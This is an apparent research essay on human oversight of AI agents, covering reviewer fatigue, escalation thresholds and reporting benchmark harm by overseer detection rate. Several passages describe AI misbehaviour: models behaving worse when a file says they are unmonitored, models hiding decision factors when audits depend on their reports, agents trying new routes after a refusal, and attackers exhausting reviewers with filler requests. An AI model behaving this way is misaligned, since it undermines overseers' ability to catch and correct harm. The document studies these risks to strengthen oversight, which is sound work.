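The simulated shop offers some evidence that a model can catch its own errors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failing runs but had the second-highest score as a supervisor. As an agent it ran with reasoning turned off, while as a supervisor it reasoned at length before each decision, which may have helped it catch mistakes it made when acting quickly. An evaluator can check for shared errors by giving several overseers one agent's harmful actions and comparing their detection rates with their rates on other agents' errors.

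## How requests for approval affect the overseer's attention

An agent can lower its overseer's detection rate, d, by asking for approval too often. A person who reads the first requests carefully may be approving later ones by habit long before the 200th, so d may depend partly on how often the agent and its harness ask.

### A simulated reviewer with limited capacity

In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026), the independent researcher Emre Turan simulated this problem for a coding agent. Turan labelled 125 actions: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as never acceptable. The last two groups counted as dangerous. Many of the 125 actions were deliberately hard to judge, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold went ahead, and the rest went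 to a simulated reviewer.

The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action. It depends on l, the number of reviews so far, and on C, the number the reviewer can do before attention starts to fall:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Beyond the capacity C, reliability drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. For a C of 25, the formula gives these values:

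| Reviews so far (l) | Reliability (r) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | 100% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 40 | 70% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 60 | 30% |
| 65 or more | 20% |

Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Let through at the best rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
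| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, a reviewer who saw all 125 actions would stop about 36 of the 83 dangerous ones, while one who saw only 80 actions would stop about 48.

This result follows from an assumed fatigue curve. No people took part, and Turan calls it a modelling result that needs a human study. The result also depends on the order of the actions. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the list, escalating everything would have let through about 51% instead of 57%, so they probably came later than average.

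The best rate of 64% doesn't apply to everyday work either. Two-thirds of the actions in this set were dangerous, so even a perfect guard would have escalated 66% of the set. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect guard would escalate 0.1%.

### Why harm is lowest at a middle rate

In the formula R = h(1 − qd), sending more actions for approval raises q, the share of harmful actions that the overseer sees. If the overseer tires, it also lowers d, the share of those actions that the overseer catches. Harm (R) is lowest when qd is highest.

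The table shows an invented session of 200 actions, ten of them harmful. As the harness lowers its threshold, it sends the riskiest-looking actions for review first, so q rises quickly and then levels off. The reviewer has a capacity of 25, and the harmful requests are evenly spread among the others.

| Requests | q | d | Harmful actions that skip review | Harmful actions the reviewer misses | Total harm |
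|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 100% | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 75% | 88% | 2.5 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 80 | 90% | 66% | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 125 | 96% | 49% | 0.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 100% | 38% | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

If the harness makes an extra request while the reviewer is fresh, every later request moves one place further down the fatigue curve. In a session of more than 65 requests, the reliabilities of the later reviews fall by a combined 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. If a share s of those later requests are harmful, the reviewer will stop 0.8s fewer harmful actions on average. The extra request therefore reduces harm only if the chance that its own action is harmful is greater than 0.8s, so asking about an action much safer than the typical request increases harm overall.

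In this model, further requests don't lower reliability once it has reached 20%, so the harness might as well escalate everything from then on. A real reviewer might instead stop reading the requests altogether or turn them off.

The model also starts with a reviewer who never misses anything, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session. Multiplying Turan's whole reliability curve by 0.17 doesn't change the best escalation rate, because qd shrinks by the same factor at every rate. But 90% of dangerous actions would get through at the best rate and 93% with everything escalated, so finding the best rate would hardly matter with such a poor reviewer.

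### Hiding a harmful request among harmless ones

An attacker could tire a reviewer on purpose. Turan simulated an attack that hides one malicious action among harmless filler actions. With a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, the reviewer approved the malicious one about 40% of the time after 50 filler actions. With a guard that escalated 26% of them, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 filler actions. By about 250, it succeeded 80% of the time, the most the fatigue curve allows.

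The less demanding guard therefore delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. In the simulation, the malicious action reaches the reviewer under both guards, but in practice, a higher threshold makes it easier for an attacker to write a command that skips review.

### Whose judgment sets the best rate

The best escalation rate depends on which actions count as dangerous. To see how much reviewers might differ, Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity.

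For example, if reviewers used three labels equally often, two reviewers would agree by chance on a third of actions. A kappa of 0.52 would then mean that they agreed on 68% of actions.

The cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well (kappa 0.71), while the pragmatic one agreed less with either (0.42 and 0.47). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. A perfect guard would therefore escalate 30% of the actions by the pragmatic reviewer's standard and 64% by the cautious reviewer's.

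Because all three reviewers were language models, the kappa shows how much their instructions changed the labels. Human reviewers might agree more or less often. The reference labels are also limited, since they are one person's judgments and matched the majority of the simulated reviewers on only 74% of actions.

### Earlier work on deferring to people

Turan credits the main ideas to research on learning to defer, in which a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Most of this work assumes the person is equally accurate all day.

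*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) limits how many cases a program can send to each person. Without such limits, the program would send every case to the best expert. The paper's method, DeCCaF, reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average in tests on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts. In these tests, an analyst's chance of error depends on the case but not on the number of cases already reviewed, so the tests don't account for fatigue.

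*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a later method that accounts for fatigue. The simulated person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. In one example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and then falls towards 70%. Each case sent to the person adds to the workload, while cases the program handles add nothing, so the program has to account for how each decision will affect the person's later accuracy. On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods at every division of the work tested.

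Zhang and colleagues based the shape of their curve on psychological research but did not fit it to data from people doing these tasks. The curve also doesn't allow for recovery within a session. Breaks could completely change the best escalation rate. In Turan's model with a capacity of 25, five fresh reviewers who each took 25 of the 125 requests would stop every dangerous action, so escalating everything would be the best policy.

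In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) let the program track a person's accuracy instead of assuming a fixed curve. From records of people sorting pictures into categories such as cats and ships, they picked out nine people who had passed the attention checks but were at least ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their sessions. Because the researchers looked for falling accuracy, the nine don't show how common such declines are. When they replayed 200 real answers from each of three of these people, the tracking method improved the combined accuracy of person and program by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over a method that ignored time. The smallest gain could be due to chance.

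Tired people can become too strict. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning, so false alarms were more common later. An overseer who tired in this way would block more harmless actions instead of approving everything.

If a harness sends fewer requests when the overseer seems tired, it also provides fewer chances to detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring to the overseer just to check for one. Their method also requires knowing whether the overseer's past answers were right, which is rarely clear for approval requests unless someone has planted errors among them.

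### What happens when people receive fewer requests

In Yan's experiment on everyday assistants, one group of 34 people had to judge all 18 of the agent's actions. For another 44 people, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and left ten to judge, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Both groups therefore reviewed the same share of harmful actions, q.

| | All actions | Screened actions |
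|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 |
| Overreaching actions approved | 40.3% | 46.1% |
| Average time per request | 8 s | 12 s |

Screening out harmless requests did not improve detection, even though it raised the share of overreaching requests from 39% to 70%. The difference in approvals between the two groups could easily be chance. The group that saw the screened requests spent longer on each one, but overreaching actions may take longer to judge.

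This shows that a shorter list won't necessarily make people more careful, but it doesn't refute Turan's model, because a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still be fresh after 18 requests. A third group, who wrote their own permission rules, received 10.9 requests on average and blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the first group. The rules affected which actions these participants saw, so the number of requests may not have caused the difference.

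Much larger numbers of requests can lead people to stop reviewing them. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some users turn off approvals because of sessions with hundreds of prompts. Turning approvals off reduces q to zero, which is worse than any level of fatigue in the simulation.

### The harm that nobody sees

Sending fewer requests reduces harm only if the gain in attention outweighs the loss in coverage. If q is the share of harmful actions sent to the overseer and d is the share of those the overseer catches, then qd has to rise. If the harness stops sending one in ten of the harmful actions that the overseer used to see, d has to rise by about 11% of its old value to compensate, for example from 60% to about 67%.

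Yan's screening model sent every overreaching action to the overseer, so screening didn't reduce coverage. Other harnesses are less accurate. In AmPermBench, more than a third of the unauthorized actions were file edits that skipped review. Turan's guard had to escalate nearly every safe action to catch every dangerous one. A harness that can't separate dangerous actions from safe ones has no good way to reduce the demands on its overseer's attention.

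Turan proposes a study to fit r(l) to real reviewers. The study should place the harmful request at a random point in each person's session, so that differences between the people or the requests can't explain a fall in detection. It should also measure the false-alarm rate, to distinguish fatigue from growing reluctance to object, and test how well people recover after breaks.

The best escalation rate depends on which harmful actions the harness doesn't send for review as well as on the fatigue curve, so even a perfect measurement of the curve would not determine it. To find the best rate, researchers would have to assign people at random to different escalation rates, give them the same underlying set of actions, and count all the harm, including harm from actions that skip review. The sessions would have to be long and the harmful actions rare, as in ordinary work. If each person saw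 one harmful request, researchers would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between catch rates of 50% and 60%.

### When an agent expects to be checked

The agent may also behave more carefully when it expects a check. If so, the number of harmful actions it attempts, h, will be lower in a test with a visible overseer than in unsupervised use. Suppose an agent attempts four harmful actions per 100 tasks when it expects checks and ten when it doesn't. An evaluator who tested it with an overseer and then set d to 0 in the formula would predict four harmful actions per 100 unsupervised tasks instead of ten.

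*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) provides direct evidence that training can make an agent's conduct depend on oversight. In its tests, a model received a request that conflicted with a written policy, while a file in its workspace indicated whether anyone was monitoring it. After reinforcement learning, versions of Kimi-K2.6 complied with the policy less often when the file indicated no monitoring. They were also more likely to describe those unmonitored runs as real, so the misbehaviour did not come from believing they were in a test. The experiment does not measure how often ordinary agents behave this way.

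Research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, offers similar but less direct evidence, because a model can recognize a test without expecting an overseer to check each action. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal computations to make it less likely to mention being tested. The model then took more harmful actions in some scenarios designed to tempt it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

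Changes in wording are weaker evidence. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2. The agents' vocabulary became about 25% more varied over a debate when they were told that researchers were monitoring them, and 18% more varied when they were told they had an audience that wasn't monitoring them. The experiment didn't test whether the agents acted more carefully.

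An agent might also become less careful because it expects an overseer to catch its errors. None of these experiments tests this. If the agent attempted ten harmful actions with an overseer and four without one, and the overseer saw all ten, the overseer would have to catch more than 60% of them to reduce the number that get through.

The rule for choosing what to check can also affect what an agent reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested five models that had to report which factors influenced a decision. The models left out factors that had mattered more often when the chance of an audit depended on what they reported. A harness that relies on an agent's own description of an action's risk could create the same incentive and so lower q. In a simulation with an ideal rational agent, a minimum audit rate that applied whatever the agent reported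 restored truthful reports.

Agents may also look for a way around a refusal. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Each new attempt can give the overseer another request to review.

### Whether agents weaken oversight over months and years

The fatigue models cover a single session. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents also erodes the skills that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. A programmer who stops writing code may gradually lose the ability to recognize a dangerous command, and rest won't restore it.

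They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them. If tired overseers approve confident summaries and simplified plans, training will favour agents that produce more of both, which makes careful review harder. Agents might also learn which failures their overseers are unlikely to notice.

Much of the evidence for this argument is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early studies of how AI use affects thinking. To show that agents weaken oversight, researchers would need to measure the same people's detection rates before and after months of working with agents. The feedback loop is also still a prediction, because nobody has yet demonstrated the whole loop.

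One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. That makes the user's task harder but doesn't rule out learning. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions had performed.

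Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that show when an overseer has stopped noticing problems. A missed planted error could trigger a break or retraining. They warn that employers could also use records of missed errors to monitor and judge their staff.

These measures may not be enough if agents produce requests faster than people can read them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), says one risk of systems with many agents is that oversight becomes overloaded before humans can intervene. If ten agents each sent five requests an hour to a reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer would reach that limit in half an hour, although no single agent had asked very often.

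## Whether benchmarks should report results by overseer detection rate

Instead of giving one safety score, a benchmark could report how much harm an agent does at several detection rates. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A safety score obtained with an overseer depends on the overseer's detection rate.
2. The detection rate in the benchmark differs from the rate in actual use.
3. The difference can change a decision, such as which of two agents is safer or whether an agent is safe enough to use.
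4. Reporting results by detection rate would reveal this at an acceptable cost.

### Whether the score depends on the overseer

Residual harm is R = h(1 − qd), so the score depends on the detection rate d whenever the agent attempts some harm (h > 0) and the overseer sees some of it (q > 0).

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that check people's work. It responds to LabSafety Bench, whose designers concluded that current models are unsafe to use in laboratories because they identify no more than 70% of hazards. Radpour calculates that if a researcher catches 80% of hazards and a model catches 70%, 6% escape both. If the researcher is tired and catches 50%, 15% escape. The model's score is the same in both cases, so it can't show how safe the laboratory is.

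The calculation multiplies the two miss rates (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), which assumes that the errors are independent. If the model missed every hazard that the researcher missed, 20% would escape, the same as without the model. Radpour acknowledges this and wants benchmarks to measure how far the errors overlap and whether people act on the model's warnings. One reason to expect smaller gains than calculated is an analysis of 106 studies, cited by Chatrath and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

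In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, detection ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so some people who accept that the score depends on the overseer may still object that one number can't describe an overseer. For a single agent, this variation doesn't matter much, because the expected harm depends only on the average detection rate for that agent's harmful requests.

The objection is much stronger when we compare agents. A plot of harm against d would show the same line for the invented Agents C and D, because h and q are the same for both. But the same reviewer catches 84% of C's errors and only 50% of D's, which are mostly silent. Comparing the two agents at the same d would therefore hide a threefold difference in harm.

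Different errors also call for different kinds of checking. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An attentive reader of the transcript might have caught these errors. The other 28% of transcripts contained no such evidence, so an overseer would have had to look elsewhere, for example by checking the agent's beliefs against the files. An overseer who only reads transcripts could therefore have a high detection rate for some errors and a near-zero rate for others.

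The score does depend on the detection rate, then, but a benchmark that compares agents needs separate rates for different kinds of error.

### Whether the rate differs in actual use

Some benchmarks score an agent as if its overseer caught every error. In experiments, people caught between 14% and 76% of agents' errors on average, so the assumed rate is clearly too high for human overseers. When a benchmark uses a simulated overseer, it is harder to predict whether that overseer catches more or fewer errors than a person would. We also lack a study that tests the same overseers on a benchmark and in their ordinary work.

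Companies can't fill this gap from their existing records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, notes that a log of accepted and rejected work is no evidence that the reviewer told good work from bad.

Planted errors can provide that evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that banks occasionally insert wrong but harmless proposals, block them before they take effect, and measure how many the reviewers catch. The paper is a draft from a group that includes a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks and staff of MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks.

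A profile in this scheme documents how one institution has set up one agent, including how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and what controls limit it. In one tier of independence, a person approves every important action. In the next, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. Hsu and colleagues would assign the tier based on how people actually behave. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent would move to the more independent tier, even if its settings require approval for everything. The evidence would include how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch the planted errors.

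This is close to measuring d in actual use, but the measurement affects the agent's tier rather than an estimate of harm. Hsu and colleagues don't say what catch rate separates the tiers, and they note that any thresholds need field testing. They share Mitchell and colleagues' concern that employers could use the results against staff.

Measuring one reviewer's detection rate would take a long time. Suppose she answers 50 requests a day and one in 100 is a planted error. She would see about ten planted errors in a month. If she caught eight, the 95% confidence interval for her rate would run from 44% to 97%. A team of 25 reviewers would see about 260 in a month, enough to estimate the team's average to within roughly five percentage points if the reviewers' decisions were independent. In the examples that Hsu and colleagues give, a profile is valid for only a month, so a small team might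 never have an estimate that is both precise and current.

Planting more errors would speed up the measurement, but it would also make errors more common, and people catch a larger share of common errors than rare ones. The measured detection rate might therefore hold only while the planting continued. Hsu and colleagues list a related research question, whether such tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real operations.

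One objection is that detection rates do not transfer between tasks. If they don't, a rate measured on refunds would be a poor guide to the rate on database commands. A benchmark also has to fix in advance what counts as a correct result, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that users' standards for this are subjective and can change.

But poor transfer is also a reason not to build one detection rate into a score. If the benchmark reports harm at several rates, a company can use its own estimate, which can often be rough. A company that believes its staff catch between 40% and 75% of errors can conclude that Agent B would do less harm than Agent A, because that whole range is below the 80% break-even rate. A company that can't rule out any rate between 0% and 100% learns only the best and worst cases.

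### Whether the difference changes a decision

Chatrath and colleagues' study of patient-record audits shows this effect with real AI systems. Working alone, GPT-5.4 reached the right verdict in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a 76% target with a safety margin, GPT-5.4 would have to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

The systems differ because Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicts its mistakes better. If we pick one right verdict and one wrong verdict at random, Sonnet 5 is more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 (counting ties as half). Sonnet 5 therefore sends fewer correct verdicts for review.

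The study assumes that reviewers resolve 90% of the cases sent to them, and we can use the published tables to convert this into something closer to a detection rate. Sonnet 5 would send 111 of the 375 test cases for review, and its verdict was already right in about 61 of them. To resolve 90% of the 111, reviewers would have to correct about 39 of the 50 wrong verdicts, or 78%, and leave all the right ones unchanged. The equivalent rate for GPT-5.4 is 77%.

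| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent for review | 147 | 111 |
| Wrong verdicts among them | 65 | 50 |
| Share of wrong verdicts corrected, as assumed | 77% | 78% |
| Share that must be corrected to qualify | 56% | 28% |

At these review thresholds, a hospital whose clinicians corrected 40% of the wrong verdicts could therefore use Sonnet 5 but not GPT-5.4, although the two models are almost equally accurate on their own.

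The hospital could also respond to weaker reviewers by sending them more cases. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the procedure, each time assuming a different rate of review success and choosing new thresholds. The table shows the share of cases that four of the systems would send for review.

| Assumed review success | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 35.7% | 22.4% |
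| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% | 35.7% | 22.4% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 21.3% | 22.4% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 22.4% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 10.4% |

The difference between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is 1.6 percentage points with perfect reviewers, but 27 points with reviewers who resolve 80% of cases. An evaluator who assumed perfect review would see almost no reason to prefer Sonnet 5.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 swap ranks twice as the assumed detection rate, d, rises. Each system states only a limited number of confidence levels, so its review share falls in steps as d increases. Two agents with a fixed q can swap ranks only once as d rises, but that limit doesn't apply when the harness adjusts q to suit the overseer.

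The share of cases that reviewers are assumed to resolve also determines whether some systems are worth using. If reviewers resolve 80% of cases, nine of the 16 systems would have to send every case to a clinician. At 90%, only one would, and at 100%, none would.

Assuming too high a success rate can even lead to a worse choice. With an assumed rate of 80%, GLM-5.2 would meet the target because the procedure would send 37.6% of its cases for review. With an assumed rate of 85% or more, the procedure would send only 10.9%, and the system would narrowly fail the final test.

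These results come from one kind of task, and the study assumes that reviewers are as accurate reviewing all the cases as reviewing a fifth of them. If reviewers tire from the larger load, the systems that need the most review would do worse than the table suggests.

An agent's score without an overseer is sometimes enough. It ranks two agents correctly if they have the same q and face the same d, and it gives a worst case as long as the agent attempts no more harm when someone is watching. For example, Agent B attempts four harmful actions per 100 tasks, so a company that could tolerate five wouldn't need to know anything about its overseers.

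But this score can't help a company that relies on its overseers to make an agent acceptable. It can also rank agents wrongly when their harnesses differ, as it does for Agents A and B under a vigilant overseer.

The agent may also behave differently depending on how closely the user follows its work. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) treats user engagement as a factor that can itself affect safety. It varies how engaged a scripted user is during long operations tasks, then scores the final state of the workspace. If engagement affects how much harm an agent attempts, a test without a user measures h for only one situation.

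### What the extra results would cost

If an agent doesn't react to refusals, the evaluator needs only one set of runs. The agent works in an isolated environment with a program that approves every request, and the evaluator counts the harmful actions and how many of them the harness sent for approval. Those two counts give h and q, from which anyone can calculate R for any d. Chatrath and colleagues likewise used the same 12,000 saved runs to compare five assumptions.

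If the agent may react, the evaluator can run the tasks again with a program that blocks every harmful request. If the measured harm matches the calculated harm, a straight line between the two results is a reasonable estimate. If it doesn't, the evaluator needs runs at detection rates in between. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, each run five times per detection rate, testing two rates takes 5,000 runs and testing five takes 12,500.

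Labelling the harmful actions may cost more than the runs. Many benchmarks already list forbidden actions, so their designers have done much of this work. Other benchmarks check only the final result, so someone would have to go through the agent's requests and decide which were harmful. Reviewers will disagree about some requests, as the simulated reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* did.

Detection rates also leave out false alarms and review time, so a report that gave only harm at each d would be seriously flawed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Both guards could have the same residual harm at a given d but give the reviewer very different amounts of work.

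Radpour gives false alarms little weight, describing them as "operational friction" and a missed hazard as a catastrophe. That may be reasonable in a chemistry laboratory, where a false alarm takes a moment's thought and a missed hazard can cause an explosion. It is less reasonable for an agent that sends hundreds of approval requests, since people who receive too many may turn approvals off.

Evaluators can solve this by reporting costs alongside harm. Chatrath and colleagues calculate the cost per case as the cost of running the agent plus the cost of a review times the share of cases reviewed. If a run cost $1 and a review $20, Sonnet 5 would cost $6.92 per case and GPT-5.4 $8.84. Canale and Soulis instead publish their supervisors' scores under four different penalties for each interruption, so readers can choose the penalty that fits their work.

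Developers may also choose an overseer that makes their agents look safer. The developer of Agent A could truthfully report 1.5 harmful actions per 100 tasks with an automatic approver that catches 89% of errors, but a customer whose staff caught 14% of errors would see 8.7 harmful actions per 100 tasks. Hsu and colleagues recognize that vendors have reasons to seek a favourable classification.

Reporting by detection rate makes this harder if the benchmark's designers choose the rates and every developer has to report all of them, but easier if developers can choose which one to report. For results meant to be compared between institutions, Hsu and colleagues would have an independent assessor test each agent in a shared environment, with hidden scenarios that change over time. They also rate the evidence for each of the four parts of a profile and use the lowest rating as the overall one,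 so that strong evidence for one part doesn't obscure weak evidence for another. A benchmark could follow the same principle by listing the result under its least vigilant overseer first.

Developers could still adjust an agent's approval rules until it did well with the benchmark's overseers. Chatrath and colleagues show how much this can matter, even without intent to deceive. They chose each system's review threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. When they chose thresholds that only just met the target on the first half, 46% of the resulting policies passed on the second, compared with 95% when they required an extra five percentage points on the first half. Overseer benchmarks would also need separate tasks for choosing approval rules and for testing them.

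### Five reporting formats

An evaluator who accepts the argument still has to decide what to publish.

| Format | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Curve of harm over d | Finding the harm at any detection rate | Treats all errors as equally easy to catch |
| Harm at d = 0 and d = 1 | Finding the worst and best cases cheaply | Readers must estimate what lies between |
| Break-even detection rate | Making one specific choice | Changes with each rival or safety target |
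| Fixed reference overseers | Comparing agents under the same conditions | May not resemble the reader's own overseers |
| Separate rates by type of error | Comparing agents that make different errors | Needs more labels and more data |

When harm falls in a straight line as the detection rate rises, the two end points determine the whole curve, so they are enough to rank two agents at every shared detection rate.

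A break-even rate is easy to use but gives less information. Comparing 16 agents would require up to 120 break-even rates, one for each pair. Chatrath and colleagues avoid this by comparing each system with a fixed target, which needs only one number per system. But a reader who wants a different target needs a different number, and the rate doesn't show how much harm remains at detection rates above or below it. A single rate would also mislead for a pair like GPT-5.5 and Opus 5, whose ranking changes more than once as the detection rate varies.

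Fixed reference overseers account for differences between errors because each overseer judges the actual requests. They can be language models, people or programs with set miss rates. A benchmark that uses language models as overseers has to fix the model version and settings. In Canale and Soulis's shop, the two best supervisors also reasoned the most, writing about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (words or parts of words) per decision, while GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 1,000. The amount of reasoning may have affected the results, and a benchmark that named only the models would leave it out.

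Programs with a fixed detection rate for each type of error avoid the problem of models changing, and anyone can run them. They are only as realistic as the rates their designers choose. At least one program should have low rates, because some groups of people catch very few errors.

The formats work best together. A reasonable minimum would be to report harm at both end points, harm under two reference overseers, and a breakdown by type of error. Readers could calculate most of the other figures from these.

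### A sample results table

Suppose Agent G completes 500 tasks with every request approved. It takes 40 harmful actions, or 8.0 per 100 tasks, and its harness sends 34 of them for approval, so q is 0.85. The benchmark has two reference overseers, one hurried and one careful. The hurried overseer catches 30% of requests that would destroy data, 15% of those that would reveal private data and 5% of those that would exceed the user's instructions. The careful overseer catches 90%, 70% and 50%, respectively. The table assumes that Agent G doesn't react to refusals.

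| Per 100 tasks | No overseer | Hurried | Careful | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that destroy data | 4.0 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Actions that reveal private data | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Actions that exceed instructions | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| **All harmful actions** | **8.0** | **6.5** | **2.7** | **1.2** |
| Average detection rate | 0% | 22% | 78% | 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
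| Review time | None | 75 min | 200 min | Not defined |

A company that can tolerate three harmful actions per 100 tasks could use Agent G with the careful overseer but not with the hurried one. Careful review would prevent about 3.8 more harmful actions per 100 tasks and take an extra 125 minutes, or about 33 minutes for each additional harmful action prevented. It would also block 12 more harmless requests. With these figures, the company can decide whether careful review is worthwhile, which it couldn't do with a single safety score.

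The breakdown is also useful to the developer. Actions that exceed the user's instructions account for a quarter of the harm without an overseer, but half of the harm that remains with the careful one. More than half of those remaining actions never reach the overseer, so changing the escalation rules would help more than finding a better overseer.

Below the table, the benchmark could give two break-even rates. Agent G meets the limit of three harmful actions when the average detection rate is at least 74%. It does less harm than Agent B when both agents' overseers catch more than 83% of the errors they see.

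The benchmark should also report how uncertain these rates are. If Agent G's 40 harmful actions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its rate without an overseer would run from 5.7 to 10.9 per 100 tasks. The rate with a perfect overseer is based on only six actions, so its interval runs from 0.4 to 2.6. The careful overseer's result of 2.7 is therefore too close to the limit of three for the company to be confident that Agent G meets it.

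### Precedents in medicine

Medical regulators already ask how people perform when they use an AI system, as well as how the system performs alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates programs that mark possible abnormalities on medical images, such as lung nodules on X-rays. It requires the makers of some of them to show that clinicians read images better with the program than without it. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains how to design such a study. A companion document, *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, has separate sections for the program's performance alone and its performance with clinicians.

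The consultancy Innolitics reproduces results from the filing for one such program, which looks for dark areas near the roots of teeth on X-rays. The program alone found 66.4% of the marked areas. In a separate study, readers' sensitivity was 16.2 percentage points higher with the program than without it. Nobody could have calculated this gain from the first result, because the gain depends on which areas the readers would have found anyway and whether they trusted the program's marks.

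The FDA's guidance also lists factors that can change how well clinicians do with the same program, including whether they see the marks immediately or only after a first reading, how many marks there are, what the marks look like, and whether they know which abnormalities the program can find. Similar details of an approval request could change an overseer's detection rate, so a benchmark that reports the rate should also describe the interface.

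The FDA wants enough cases from each important group of patients to estimate performance for that group, much as a benchmark would need enough errors of each type. It also acknowledges that clinical conditions are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Studies in clinics may be impractical when a disease is rare, because they would need too many patients. In the dental study, 190 of the 379 X-rays showed at least one dark area, so the readers weren't searching for something rare. Their sensitivity could be lower where most X-rays are normal.

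Unlike a radiology program, an agent can itself cause the harm its overseer is meant to catch. A program that misses a nodule hasn't caused the disease, and the radiologist would have had to read the image anyway. But an agent takes actions that would not otherwise have happened, and somebody has to watch for its mistakes. The FDA compares clinicians with and without the program, while a benchmark for agents would compare the agent with and without an overseer. The FDA also assumes a particular group of trained users, whereas the same agent may work for an expert programmer at one company and a beginner at another.

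### Precedents in nuclear power and driving

Nuclear engineers have long treated the person who checks someone else's work as a part of the system that can fail. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, describe methods for estimating human error, the best known of which is the technique for human error rate prediction. An analyst divides a job into steps and gives each step a probability of error. If a second person checks the work, the analyst adds a probability that the checker misses the error. This probability depends on how the check is done, for example whether the checker follows a written list.

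If a worker leaves a valve in the wrong position once in 100 times and the checker misses one in five of these errors, the valve stays in the wrong position once in 500 times, assuming the errors are independent. This is the same calculation as h(1 − d). The analyst has to write down the checker's failure probability, so other engineers can question it or try a different value. Readers can't do this with a benchmark that counts every approved action as safe.

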